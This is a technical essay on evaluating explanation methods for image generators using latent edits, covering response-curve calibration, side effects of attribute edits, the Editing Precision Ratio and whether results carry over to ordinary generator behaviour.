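The most detailed measurements come from Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*. They edited BigGAN images by shifting, zooming, rotating and recolouring them. For each kind of edit, they looked for one latent direction that would work for all 1,000 image categories. To find it, they changed the pixels of a generated picture directly, for example by moving everything 20 pixels to the right, then adjusted the direction until moving the latent code along it by a matching amount gave nearly the same picture. They used 20,000 random codes for training.

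This gives α a natural unit, such as pixels or degrees. For zoom, α is the logarithm of the zoom factor, so doubling the size and halving it are equally far from zero, and two doublings add up to a fourfold zoom. Even a well-chosen edit scale may therefore need a transformation before equal steps produce equal changes.

The visible change still lagged behind α. When Jahanian and colleagues zoomed in on a Persian cat, the cat always stopped growing before it reached the target size. They measured shifts with an object detector, which draws a box around the main object. The most common position of the box's centre could move only between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height.

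Large edits also damaged the images. The researchers measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is higher when the generated ones look less real. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels and increased for zooms beyond a factor of eight. Zooming in and zooming out affected FID differently, so a safe range for positive α may not be safe for negative α.

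Comparing neighbouring scales in 1,000 images showed how much each additional step changed the picture. For zooms and shifts, the steps near zero made the most visible difference, and later steps made less and less. For colour and rotation, the rate of change was steady. So the response curve depends on the attribute, even when the generator and the method of finding directions stay the same. But a steady rate of visual change doesn't prove that the intended attribute is changing steadily, because the comparison counts every difference between the pictures.

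Jahanian and colleagues suspected that these limits came from the training photographs. For 100 categories, they generated 200 images each at a large positive and a large negative scale and measured the difference in the attribute's average between the two. They then compared this difference with how much the attribute varied in real photographs of the category. Zooming had little effect on robins, which appear at similar sizes in the photographs, and more on laptops, which appear at many sizes.

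The correlation between the two quantities was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical shifts and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. These relationships are clear but modest. Even for brightness, the variety of the photographs accounts for only about a third of the differences between categories. The correlations fit the formula from Plumerault and colleagues, in which an attribute that varies little across images has a shallow response curve.

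### Curved paths and retrained generators

A curved path is a possible remedy when a straight one gives an uneven response, but Jahanian and colleagues concluded that straight paths worked about as well overall. They made the curved path with a small network that takes a latent code and returns a slightly changed one. Applying it four or five times covered the same range as their straight path. For zooms, the curved path came closer to the requested size, but the pictures looked less realistic.

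Later work is less favourable to straight paths. *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs* reports that some attributes are hard to change with straight shifts, particularly in images other than faces. *WarpedGANSpace* (2021) finds that curved paths produce steeper and cleaner changes. Steeper changes help when editing a picture, but a test needs steps that change the image equally, and a steep change can be just as uneven as a gradual one.

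*GAN steerability without optimization* argues that a path should have an end point, because a generator trained on centred objects cannot move an object very far without damaging the image. Each of the paper's curved paths converges to an end point, so each step must eventually change the image less than the one before. The number of steps would therefore be a poor way to define the true change.

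Jahanian and colleagues also tried changing the generator. They trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, added shifted and zoomed copies to its training data, and then trained the generator and the latent direction together. The edits matched the requested amounts more closely and worked over a wider range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, neither this nor their other methods produced realistic edits. Retraining also causes a problem for testing explanations, because the tester ends up with a different generator from the one they wanted to explain.

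### Small edits and rank order

The easiest remedy is to use only small edits, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. In the tanh example, the perfect method's mean absolute error is 0.015 with scales of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. The tester can check whether the range is small enough by doubling the scale and seeing whether the attribute change also doubles. Going from 0.125 to 0.25 multiplies the change in the smile by 1.97, while going from 0.5 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.65.

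Small edits are harder to detect, though. If each report has a random error of about 0.1, an edit of 0.125 produces a change barely larger than the error. Good results on small edits are also weak evidence of good results on large ones. For glasses, a small range of edit strengths might produce no visible change.

Scoring only the order of the reports is just as cheap and works for any curve that keeps rising, though it can't detect exaggeration.

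Saturation is a problem even for rank measures. The smiles at α = 2 and α = 3 differ by only 0.03. If a method's reports have normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will order these two edits correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 98% for α = 0.5 and α = 1. A low rank score could therefore mean that the tester included too many edits that look alike. It is fairer to leave out pairs whose measured difference is too small for people to see.

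### Measuring the response curve

When the size of the change matters, the tester can measure the curve and use it as the ground truth:

1. Generate a set of practice faces at every edit scale.
2. Measure the smile in each picture and subtract the value for the unedited face.
3. Average the results at each scale and fit a curve f that never falls as α rises.
4. On the test faces, convert the explanation's reports to the units of the measurements and compare them with f(α) instead of α.

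With f(α) = tanh(α), the error is 0 for the perfect method and 0.80 for the method that doubles every smile, which correctly ranks the perfect method first.

A standard way to fit such a curve is isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. If the average smiles at five increasing scales are 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.46 and 0.60, it replaces both 0.50 and 0.46 with 0.48. This is sensible if the dip is noise, but if the smile weakens because the image is breaking down, the fitted curve hides the problem. The tester should therefore look at the raw averages and the pictures before fitting.

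Converting α into smile is also safer than converting reported smiles back into α, because where the curve is flat, a small error in the reported smile becomes a large error in α. At α = 3, the smile is 0.995. If a method reports 0.985, it is off by only 0.01, but converting that value back gives an α of 2.44. A reported smile of 1.005 has no corresponding α.

With 100 practice faces and seven scales, each attribute needs 700 pictures and 700 measurements. The resulting curve describes an average face, so the curve for an individual face may be steeper or shallower.

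A single average can't adequately replace the curve of visible change against edit strength. *FreeSliders* criticises a common score that takes the absolute change in CLIP's match with a prompt and averages it over all the edited pictures. In a constructed example, one slider changes the match by 2, 4 and 6 at three scales, while another changes it by 6 at all three. The second slider gets the better score, with an average of 6 against 4, even though its change is abrupt.

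### Spacing the scales more evenly

Once the tester has a curve, they can choose scales that produce equal changes. In the tanh example, smiles of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 require α = 0.26, 0.55 and 0.97. Two image-editing methods do something similar automatically.

*FreeSliders* first looks for the largest useful scale. It generates pictures at scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and divides CLIP's concept score by the perceptual distance from the unedited picture. It chooses the largest scale at which this ratio is above a set threshold. For smiling, this scale was 8, far beyond the usual test range of −3 to 3, though the real limit could be anywhere between 8 and 16, the next scale tried. After repeating this for negative scales, the method fits a smooth rising curve to the CLIP scores and spaces the scales so that the score rises in equal steps.

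This takes 390 generated pictures and 31 minutes for each concept, compared with 22 minutes to train a Concept Slider. The paper reports that the procedure nearly doubles the overall score for images and audio, but the gains in its results table are smaller, the largest being from 1.83 to 2.58.

For Concept Sliders on images, the overall score rose from 2.26 to 3.11. This score combines the slider's range, the evenness of its steps and how well it preserves the original picture. Working through the formula shows that nearly all of the 0.85 gain came from the wider range, and only about 0.01 from more even steps. The procedure is therefore useful for finding how far an edit can go, but there is little evidence that it makes the steps equal. Even a large improvement in evenness would need an independent check, because CLIP both sets the spacing and measures how even it is.

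The "elastic range search" in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* measures overall visual change instead. It starts with four evenly spaced strengths and measures the perceptual distance between neighbouring pictures. Where the gap is too large, it adds a picture in the middle and moves the others to even out the gaps. It then keeps the strengths whose pictures differ enough from the original to show the edit but not so much that other things change. The distance from the original must be between 0.05 and 0.15 for a local edit such as a smile, and between 0.15 and 0.30 for a change of season or style.

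The search needs about 14 pictures and 26 seconds for each prompt, or about 43 minutes for 100 faces with different prompts. It also has drawbacks for a test besides the time it takes. Equal visual steps may not be equal steps in smile, because other parts of the picture can change too. The search also removes very weak edits, for which the correct explanation is that almost nothing changed. And since each prompt gets its own range, the strongest edit for one face may be much stronger than for another.

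The same paper proposes a smoothness score that compares each step's share of the attribute change with its share of the overall visual change. The score doesn't measure whether the attribute is proportional to α. If the glasses and all the visual change appear in a single step, the shares match and the slider gets a perfect score of 0. Among the published methods the paper compares, FluxSpace had the best smoothness score (0.33) but one of the weakest edits, while SliderEdit had the strongest edits and the worst smoothness score (0.50).

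### Training the direction to match the request

Instead of correcting the scale afterwards, one can look for a direction that changes the attribute by the requested amount. Zhuang, Koyejo and Schwing (2021), in *Enjoy Your Editing*, did this with a regressor, a network that scores each picture from 0 to 1 on 40 attributes. Their training works roughly as follows:

1. Score an unedited picture, say 0.30 for smile.
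2. Choose a random change for each attribute, say +0.50 for smile. If the result would be below 0 or above 1, reduce the change to fit.
3. Multiply each attribute's direction by the chosen change, add the results to the latent code and generate the edited picture.
4. Score the new picture and adjust the directions to bring its smile score closer to 0.80.

Other penalties keep the picture realistic and similar to the original. After training the regressor, the researchers ran this for 50,000 training steps with four codes each.

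The advantage is that one unit of α corresponds to the full range of the regressor's score for every attribute. However, the tester has to use the reduced change from step 2 as the ground truth, because a face that already scores 0.80 can gain only 0.20, even if the requested change was 0.50.

The method doesn't guarantee that the smile will change in proportion to edit strength. The edit moves the latent code along a straight line, but the smile can change unevenly along that line. Training can only find the direction and length that best fit the requested changes on average. Zhuang and colleagues also tried directions that depend on the starting picture. These can adjust for differences between faces, but each face's code still follows a straight path.

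Their evaluation does not show how closely the resulting changes match the requested ones. The tables group edited faces by the change the regressor measured, not the change requested, and report how well other attributes and the person's identity were preserved. In a user study, 40 people judged 50 pairs of landscapes with opposite settings for clouds, sunset, night or snow. This tested whether the edits were visible, but not whether the visible change was proportional to the change requested.

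### When the instrument becomes the ground truth

Calibration curves, re-spaced scales and trained directions usually depend on a regressor or CLIP to measure the attribute. The obvious objection is that the regressor or CLIP then becomes the ground truth, and α only produces images for it to score. Zhuang and colleagues use the same regressor to train their directions and measure the results, and they come close to acknowledging this objection when they call the requested score a "(pseudo-) ground truth".

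When a model such as CLIP is used to measure the visible change, its errors become part of the ground truth. Suppose viewers judge that three edits increase a smile by 1, 2 and 3 units, but CLIP's calibrated scores are 1, 2 and 2. An explanation method that also relies on CLIP could get an average error of 0, while a method that agreed with the viewers would get 0.33.

The curve's shape may also come from the classifier used to measure the change. In another constructed case, the corners of the mouth rise by exactly 1 millimetre for each unit of α, but the smile classifier gives scores of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 at α = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The smile seems to level off although the mouth moves steadily. This could happen with real face classifiers. The labels in CelebA, a face dataset that Zhuang and colleagues used for their regressor, record only whether an attribute is present, so a higher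 score may mean greater certainty that there is a smile rather than a broader smile. Their outdoor scenes had better labels for this purpose, with each attribute graded from 0 to 1.

The objection is right about scores for size. But the experimenter still knows which pictures they edited, in which direction and in what order. If the smile keeps increasing with α, scores for sign and rank order don't depend on how the instrument spaces the edits.

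For some attributes, the objection can be avoided almost entirely. Average brightness comes straight from the pixel values, without a trained network. Position and size are nearly as simple when the object stands out from its background, as in dSprites. Plumerault and colleagues went further and fitted a response curve without any attribute classifier:

1. Take a generated picture and shift it by a known distance.
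2. Search for a latent code that reproduces the shifted picture, moving in small steps because a single large search often fails.
3. Repeat for many pictures and discard the tenth of the codes that give the worst reconstructions.
4. Fit a direction and a curve that together predict the known shift from the two codes.

Each shift is measured in pixels, so the curve's units don't come from CLIP or a regressor. The method still relies on the search finding good codes, and the generator may be unable to reproduce a large shift. The tester can also check any position detector by shifting the picture from step 1 by 20 pixels and seeing whether the detector's reading changes by 20.

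Such checks matter for photographs, where finding the object does require a trained network. Plumerault and colleagues used one that marks the most noticeable part of a BigGAN image. Their size measurements seemed to fail when the object filled almost the whole picture, which they attribute to this network rather than to the edit. Jahanian and colleagues used an object detector, which works only for categories it can recognise. Both networks make errors, but anyone can check whether a box around a dog is in the right place, whereas there is no similar way to check a smile score of 0.73.

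A test could therefore begin with brightness, position and size. If a method misjudges how far a white square has moved, its reports about smiles deserve little trust. Getting the square right wouldn't show that the method is reliable on smiles, because judging a smile may require different capabilities.

For smiles and age, human ratings are the best alternative if the explanation is meant to describe what viewers can see, although these ratings are also imperfect measurements because people disagree. With 100 faces, seven edit strengths and five raters per picture, a calibration curve for each attribute needs 3,500 judgements, which would cost $42 at the rate Balakrishnan and colleagues paid.

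Ratings can saturate as well. On a five-point scale, a viewer who has given a broad smile the top score can't score a broader one higher. The tester can instead show two edits of the same face at neighbouring edit strengths and ask which smiles more. Thurstone scaling, a standard method, converts the share of people who choose the stronger edit into a distance, which is 0 if half choose it and 1 unit if 84% do. Adding up the distances between neighbours gives a response curve with no upper limit. If everyone chooses the same picture, the size of the difference can't be estimated, so the edit strengths must be close enough for some people to disagree.

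## Edits that change more than the named attribute, or act differently on different images

In a hypothetical example, a "smile" edit with α = 2 also makes the face look older, by 0.6 on an age scale with comparable units. The change in (smile, age) is therefore (2, 0.6), but the edit is labeled (2, 0).

| Report | L2 distance from the label | Cosine distance from the label | L2 distance from the actual change | Cosine distance from the actual change |
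|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The method that describes the picture correctly loses points, while the one that misses the ageing gets a perfect score. The penalty is small, a cosine distance of 0.04, but it recurs on every face, so it would consistently favour the less accurate method.

Smiling is one of the easier attributes to edit without changing others. Shen and colleagues found that its direction was almost orthogonal to the directions for other attributes in their GAN. Age and eyeglasses are harder to separate.

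### Where side effects come from

Many side effects come from correlations in the training photographs. In *SC2GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 500,000 faces generated by a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr. Older people in the photographs wear glasses more often, and the same correlation appeared in the generated faces. The part of the latent space that produces old faces mostly produces old faces with glasses, so moving a young face towards it is likely to add glasses too.

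*GANalyzer* (2023) describes an easy way to look for attributes that an edit might change together. The method averages the latent codes of faces that share an attribute and generates a picture from the average. If the average "old" face wears glasses, an edit that makes a face older will probably add them.

*A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) separates biological relations between attributes, such as that between race and skin colour, from dataset biases, such as that between gender and smiling. Greying hair is arguably part of an age edit, but added glasses are a separate change.

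The geometry of the directions gives a way to predict the size of a side effect. In the linear model of Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, moving a code by α along a unit direction d₁ changes the score for another attribute by

λ₂α(d₁ · d₂),

where d₂ is the other attribute's direction and λ₂ is its constant. If λ is 1 for both smile and age, the side effect of 0.6 in the opening example means that the two directions have a dot product of 0.3. That is a realistic amount of overlap. *Hijack-GAN* (2020) reports a cosine similarity of 0.296 between its directions for smiling and for the position of the mouth, compared with 0.035 between mouth position and gender.

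Chen and colleagues point out that learned directions are often orthogonal, with a dot product of zero, but still entangled, because the relation between two attributes can be curved. An edit along one direction can therefore change the other attribute too.

A label can also cover several traits. A smile moves the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so a method that reports raised cheeks has described part of the smile. Other combinations are less natural. *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (2020) labelled 9,900 generated faces by hand for facial weight, and the resulting direction also opened the mouth. A tester has to decide before the test which traits belong to the named attribute, because otherwise the same report could count as a correct detail or a false alarm.

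### CASL and the Editing Precision Ratio

*CASL* is an attempt to find cleaner directions inside a diffusion model. It works in four stages:

1. Record the U-Net's bottleneck activations for many images at 50 denoising steps. Train a sparse autoencoder to re-express the 512 numbers at each position as 65,536 features, most of them inactive.
2. Freeze the autoencoder. For each concept, use 1,000 real images to learn a linear map W from the features to a shift in the activations. The shift should make the picture match a phrase such as "smiling face", as judged by CLIP, without changing much else.
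3. Rank the features by the size of their weights in W and keep the top k, where k is usually 1.
4. Multiply the activity of the chosen features by α, convert the result into a shift using W, and add it to the activations during the noisier half of denoising.

The researchers call the last stage a causal probe. Finding a feature that is active in smiling faces shows only a correlation. If strengthening the feature adds a smile and little else, the feature helps cause smiles.

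The probe is not fully independent, because the direction of the shift comes from W, which the researchers had already trained to add smiles. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the shift adds a smile, but weaker evidence that the feature represents smiling.

A second test, without any editing, suggests that one feature holds only part of the information about an attribute. A classifier that used only the top feature distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces with 67.1% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. With 16 features, accuracy was 99.3% for smiling but only 81.8% for big noses.

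The researchers measure how clean an edit is with the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), mentioned earlier:

EPR = T ÷ (S + ε).

T is the average absolute change in a classifier's score for the target attribute. S is the same average over all the other attributes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The scores are logits, the classifier's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. An EPR of 1 means the target attribute changed only as much as the other attributes did on average.

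The main comparison used 32 face photographs for each attribute. In the table, "no edit" means the image went through the pipeline without any shift. SwiftEdit and MasaCtrl are editors that follow text instructions.

| Edit | No edit | Best competing method | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 (SwiftEdit) | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 (Concept Sliders) | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 (Asyrp) | 1.82 |
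| Beards | 0.76 | 2.06 (MasaCtrl) | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 (SwiftEdit) | 1.39 |

CASL leads in every row, but most of the leads are small. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the 32 images, only the lead for smiling reaches about two standard errors. CASL's score of 1.06 for big noses is also weak, because it means the nose score changed about as much as everything else.

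The ranking also depends on the classifier. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three other classifiers, SwiftEdit beat CASL on smiling with all three, scoring 4.68 to CASL's 3.63 with VGG16, for example. Other methods also beat CASL on youth and beards with all three. With VGG16, CASL scored 0.90 for big noses, slightly below the 0.91 for unedited pictures. The researchers sensibly advise using EPR only to compare methods under one fixed classifier.

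Averaging over the other attributes can also hide a large change in one of them. CelebA, the source of the attribute labels, has 40 attributes, so each edit has 39 others. An edit that moves the smile score by 3 and the age score by 3, and leaves the remaining 38 alone, has an EPR of 39. An edit that moves the smile score by 3 and all the others by 0.1 has an EPR of only 30, although it hardly ages the face.

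The 39 attributes that count as side effects of smiling include high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth. A natural smile should change both, so EPR penalises some edits for changes that make the smile convincing. EPR therefore can't replace a list of which attributes changed, by how much and in which direction.

The experiments with stronger edits are more directly useful. When the researchers edited a single feature, EPR stayed roughly constant for most concepts as the edit strength α increased. For smiling, the target change and the side effects grew in proportion. When they edited two or more features, the EPR for smiling fell as α increased. Adding more features at a fixed α also lowered it.

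The constant ratio, which they take as a sign that a single feature is pure, shows only that the mixture stays the same. The mixture could still contain a lot of ageing. In the opening example, doubling the edit at a constant mixture gives (4, 1.2). An accurate report would then have an L2 error of 1.2 against the label (4, 0), twice the previous error, while its cosine distance would still be 0.04. If the ageing grew faster than the smile, giving (4, 2), the cosine distance would rise to 0.11.

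### The same edit scale on different images

A face that is already smiling broadly has little room to smile more. Suppose the visible smile is tanh(s), where s is the code's position along the smile direction. With α = 1, a neutral face at s = 0 gains 0.76, and a smiling face at s = 1.5 gains 0.08. If the tester used the average gain of 0.42 as the truth for both, a method that measured each face perfectly would be scored as off by 0.34 on each. The tester therefore has to measure each face before and after the edit instead of relying on an average response curve.

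In some methods, the edit itself also differs between images. In *CASL* and in the patch edits of Gu and colleagues, the shift is proportional to the feature's activity in the image being edited. If the feature is more active in smiling faces, the edit will shift those faces most, even though they have the least room to smile more.

The researchers also used a different value of α for each concept (128 for smiling, 64 for big noses and 160 for narrow eyes), which they chose mainly by looking at the pictures. *Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering* describes such manual tuning as a common weakness of editing with sparse autoencoders.

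Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, ran into the same problem with objects. They trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to move an object, such as a bee or a book, into one quarter of the picture. To do this they added the object's feature vector to the activations at positions in that quarter, and subtracted it elsewhere. One strength did not work well for all objects, so they made the strength at each position proportional to the size of the activity already there:

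β_here = β × ‖Z_here‖,

where β is the chosen strength and Z_here is the list of feature activities at that position. With β = 0.5, a position whose activities have a norm of 4 gets a strength of 2, and one with a norm of 10 gets a strength of 5.

The variant used for artistic styles divides each norm by the sum of the norms over the whole image. The strengths at all positions then add up to β, so every image gets the same total strength, but distributed differently across positions.

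The scaling made the edits usable, but their effect still depended on when they were applied. In tests with ten kinds of object, edits early in denoising put the object in the intended quarter of the picture 80% of the time, compared with 35% for edits in the middle and 25% for guessing. Style edits worked better in the middle. Over 1,000 prompts, middle-stage edits brought the picture closer to the wanted style in 93% of cases, as measured by CLIP, compared with 69% for early edits. The early style edits also changed the picture much more, with an average perceptual distance from the original of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for middle-stage edits. Much of what they changed was the layout, which is a side effect when the edit is labelled "cartoon".

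In the other 7% of the middle-stage cases, a method that reported no increase in the style might well have been right, even though the edit was as strong as in the rest. This shows that normalising the activations doesn't remove the need to measure the result. The evidence concerns objects and styles, so it doesn't show how the edits would affect faces that already smile.

### Projecting out the correlated direction

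One repair is to remove the part of the smile direction that overlaps with age. Shen and colleagues do this by subtracting the projection:

d_new = d₁ − (d₁ · d₂)d₂.

In their linear model, moving along d_new leaves the second attribute unchanged. If the overlap is 0.3, d_new has length 0.95 and keeps 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the effect on smiling, so α = 2 adds 1.82 units of smile instead of 2. The tester has to recalibrate, but the loss is small. With an overlap of 0.9, only 19% of the effect would remain. This is why Chen and colleagues say that projection works badly for age and glasses, where it removes most of the intended change along with the side effect.

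Projection does help in milder cases. In their published examples, Shen and colleagues used it to add glasses without changing age or gender. In *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN*, projection reduced the mouth-opening that came with the facial-weight edit.

Edits can still have side effects after their directions are made orthogonal. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, even though they had included both hair length and facial hair among their attributes. They think the added beards are a likely reason their gender classifiers did not have higher error rates on long-haired men.

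Chen and colleagues try to correct the data from which the direction is learned. StyleGAN feeds its latent code w into 18 layer inputs, and changing the code at only some of them makes edits more local. This lets them produce rare combinations, such as old people without glasses. They then search for ordinary w codes that reproduce these pictures, add those codes to the original sample and fit the direction again. They report that adding a small number of examples makes the edits cleaner. The method leaves the generator unchanged, which is an advantage for testing explanations, but it requires a generator that can make the rare pictures.

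### Discarding impure edits

A tester could instead measure the side effects and discard the edits that have too many. But when Balakrishnan and colleagues removed the fake-looking and ambiguous faces mentioned earlier, their sets of eight matched faces shrank to an average of 5.7, so they lost many of the exact comparisons within a set. The remaining faces were also the ones whose gender was clear to people, which probably made them easier for a gender classifier.

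The same selection bias could make an explanation method look better than it is. In a made-up case, a tester has 60 young and 40 older faces and discards every smile edit that changes apparent age by more than 0.3. Smiling deepens wrinkles, so the tester keeps 54 of the young faces but only 10 of the older ones. The method's average error is 0.3 on young faces and 0.9 on older ones. Its average error would be 0.54 on all 100 faces, but it is 0.39 on the faces kept. The average would not change if the tester kept the same proportion of each group.

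Larger edits usually have larger side effects, so this rule would also discard more pictures at α = 3 than at α = 1. The remaining edits would be mostly small, which by itself lowers the correlation between reports and α, as described earlier.

The bias is hard to spot when the filter and the explanation method use the same classifier. If that classifier measures age, the filter keeps only pictures in which it found little ageing, so the method can hardly produce a false alarm about age.

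Testers can reasonably discard broken images, such as a face with three eyes, because the label has no clear meaning for them. If they discard other images, they should at least publish the share discarded for each edit scale and each kind of face. Scoring the method on the discarded edits too, against measured changes, would show how much discarding them affected the results.

### Measuring every attribute, with human raters

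The most direct fix is to replace the label (2, 0) with the measured change (2, 0.6). The tester measures every listed attribute in both pictures, subtracts, and converts the differences into common units as in the calibration described earlier. The accurate report in the opening example then has an error of 0, and the report that misses the ageing has an error of 0.6.

The full list makes the test fairer, but it has gaps and errors. It can't include a side effect that nobody thought to measure, such as the earrings that Balakrishnan and colleagues found. A classifier may also have learned to associate glasses with age, and so score a face as older when the edit added only glasses. The baseline picture needs to go through the same pipeline as the edited one, as the scores for unedited pictures in *CASL* show.

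Human raters avoid some of these problems. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to rate gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling and hair length, as well as how fake each image looked. They note that a generated face has only an apparent age, because it belongs to no real person. If glasses make a face look older to most people, its apparent age really has changed.

The raters agreed well, with a typical spread of about 0.1 of the full range among the five ratings of an image for most attributes. If their errors are independent, the standard error is roughly 0.045 for the average of five ratings and about 0.06 for the difference between two pictures. Neighbouring levels on the six-level age scale are 0.2 apart, so five raters can usually detect that one face has aged by a whole level. Detecting smaller side effects requires averaging over many faces, and with 100 faces the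 standard error falls to about 0.006.

Ratings for every attribute also let the tester find out what a method is responding to. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a gender classifier's errors from all the rated attributes together. Hair length, age and facial hair all mattered, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. Results on parliamentary portraits had suggested that skin colour was an important cause of errors. The researchers think the portraits were misleading because hair length, skin colour and gender were correlated in them.

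For an explanation method, the equivalent regression is

reported smile = b₀ + b₁ × measured smile + b₂ × measured age change.

A clearly positive b₂ would mean that the method counts ageing as smiling. The regression assumes that the relation is roughly linear and that no important attribute is missing. It is also misleading if it includes an attribute that the smile changes. For example, if smiling deepens wrinkles and the wrinkles make the face look older, holding age fixed removes part of the smile's effect.

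The regression cannot separate b₁ from b₂ if the side effect is always proportional to the intended change, for example if every edit adds exactly 0.3 units of age for each unit of smile. Collecting more data does not help. The tester needs edits that change age alone, or at least a second smile direction that adds a different amount of age per unit of smile.

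## Whether success on latent edits carries over to ordinary generator behaviour

A good score on latent edits shows that an explanation method can recover an experimenter's deliberate changes. Users of image generators usually want other things explained, such as why one word in a prompt altered the whole picture, why a generator shows people of some nationalities in costume, what fine-tuning changed, or why a hand has five fingers when the prompt asked for six. None of these is necessarily a shift along a single latent direction.

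Going from "recovers planted edits" to "explains what the generator does by itself" takes three steps:

1. From the edits in the test to other edits.
2. From edits to changes with ordinary causes, such as a new word in the prompt.
3. From a correct description of the change to a correct account of why the generator made it.

Even the step from tested edits to other edits can fail. GPT-4V tended to describe colour changes and often missed position changes, so a good score on hair colour would be weak evidence about head turns. A tester can address this by testing more attributes, but the other two steps need evidence that latent edits alone can't provide.

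### A planted age shift and the word "grandfather"

In a constructed example, an experimenter generates "a photo of a man", ages him with an edit of α = 2, and then uses the same seed for "a photo of a grandfather". The word "grandfather" also makes the man older, but it puts him in a cardigan and moves him from a street to a living room as well. The changes below are given in the order age, old-fashioned clothing, indoor setting. Method A reports only the largest change, with no error, while method B reports all three, each 0.3 too high.

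| Cause | True change | L2 error of A | L2 error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age edit | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.52 |
| The word "grandfather" | (2, 1.5, 1) | 1.80 | 0.52 |

A scores higher on the latent test, although B describes the effect of the word much better. Making all three changes together would reveal A's weakness, if the generator has usable directions for clothing and setting.

The word also has no α, so the correct answer has to be measured. Its effect may vary more between seeds than an age edit's does, with an armchair in one picture and a fishing boat in another. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying these generators, notes that minimal prompt changes can produce dramatically different images.

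In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) measured how pictures change when only the gender in the prompt changes. They took captions containing "person" or "people", replaced those words with words for women or men, and kept the seed fixed. The layout and surrounding objects often changed along with the person, for example from one musical instrument to another. In one set of captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, structural similarity averaged only 0.52 between the neutral and feminine pictures and 0.54 between the neutral and masculine ones, where 1 means identical.

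Objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for each gender, but the rates differed for objects the prompt didn't mention. A later version of the study, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, reports that the differences in objects were statistically significant in every dataset and model.

This kind of bias is a difference in frequency over many pictures. If kitchens appeared in 10% of the pictures for one word and 7% for another, a tester would need about 1,350 independent pictures per word for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A method could describe individual pairs well and still miss the bias in a test with 100 faces.

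Sometimes the cause of a feature in an image lies outside the generator. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two systems for pictures of people from 206 countries doing everyday activities. In 28.4% of the 2,060 images, the people wore traditional clothes. One system rewrote the prompts, and the word "traditional" appeared in the rewritten prompts for 50.3% of the images with traditional clothes and 16.6% of the others. A latent edit is made after any such rewriting, so it can't test whether an explanation method would find this cause.

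### Planted signals that are too easy to find

Researchers who study language models make a similar inference from planted behaviour, and some have tested it. They train a "model organism", a model with a known habit, and check whether an interpretability tool can find the habit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models. Comparing their activations before and after training revealed the purpose of the training, even on seemingly unrelated text. The paper warns that these signals are artificially strong compared with those from ordinary training on varied data.

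In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small language models with harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They looked for the habits with several tools, including an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

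With the oracle, the investigators identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned the habit by imitating a trained model's answers, and 10.8% in models where the researchers had worked the habit into an ordinary stage of training. The training method that made a habit easiest to find also varied by habit.

The tools generally did best when they could compare the trained model with the original. A latent-edit test also provides a baseline for comparison, the unedited picture at α = 0. Someone asking about a single ordinary image has no such baseline, though they can sometimes make one by removing a word from the prompt.

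These models were small and their habits deliberately simple, and training changes a model's weights while most latent edits don't. But habits of equal strength were not equally easy to find, and the same could be true of edits. A tester could age faces by the same measured amount in three ways: with a direction from labelled faces, with a Concept Slider, and by changing the text encoding. If a method's error ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the three, its score on any one would be a poor predictor of its performance on prompts.

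### Generated pictures in place of real ones

Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested whether generated pictures can replace real ones in methods that explain image classifiers, not generators. These methods, TCAV and a later version called Visual-TCAV, need example pictures of a concept such as stripes to compute a concept vector in the classifier's activations. Visual-TCAV then uses the vector to score how much stripes contribute to the answer "zebra".

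The comparison had five steps:

1. Collect real pictures of 41 textures, materials and objects, 3,860 in all, and match each concept with a relevant class.
2. Generate 200 pictures of each concept with each of three text-to-image models, using fixed prompt templates.
3. Compute one concept vector from the real pictures and one from the generated pictures, in the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers.
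4. Compare the vectors and the importance scores that result from them.
5. Have an image editor remove the concept from the class pictures, and see how far the importance scores fall.

| Source of concept pictures | Similarity to the real concept vector | Mean difference in importance | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Fall in importance after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Schnell | 0.541 | 0.039 | 0.196 | 0.016 |
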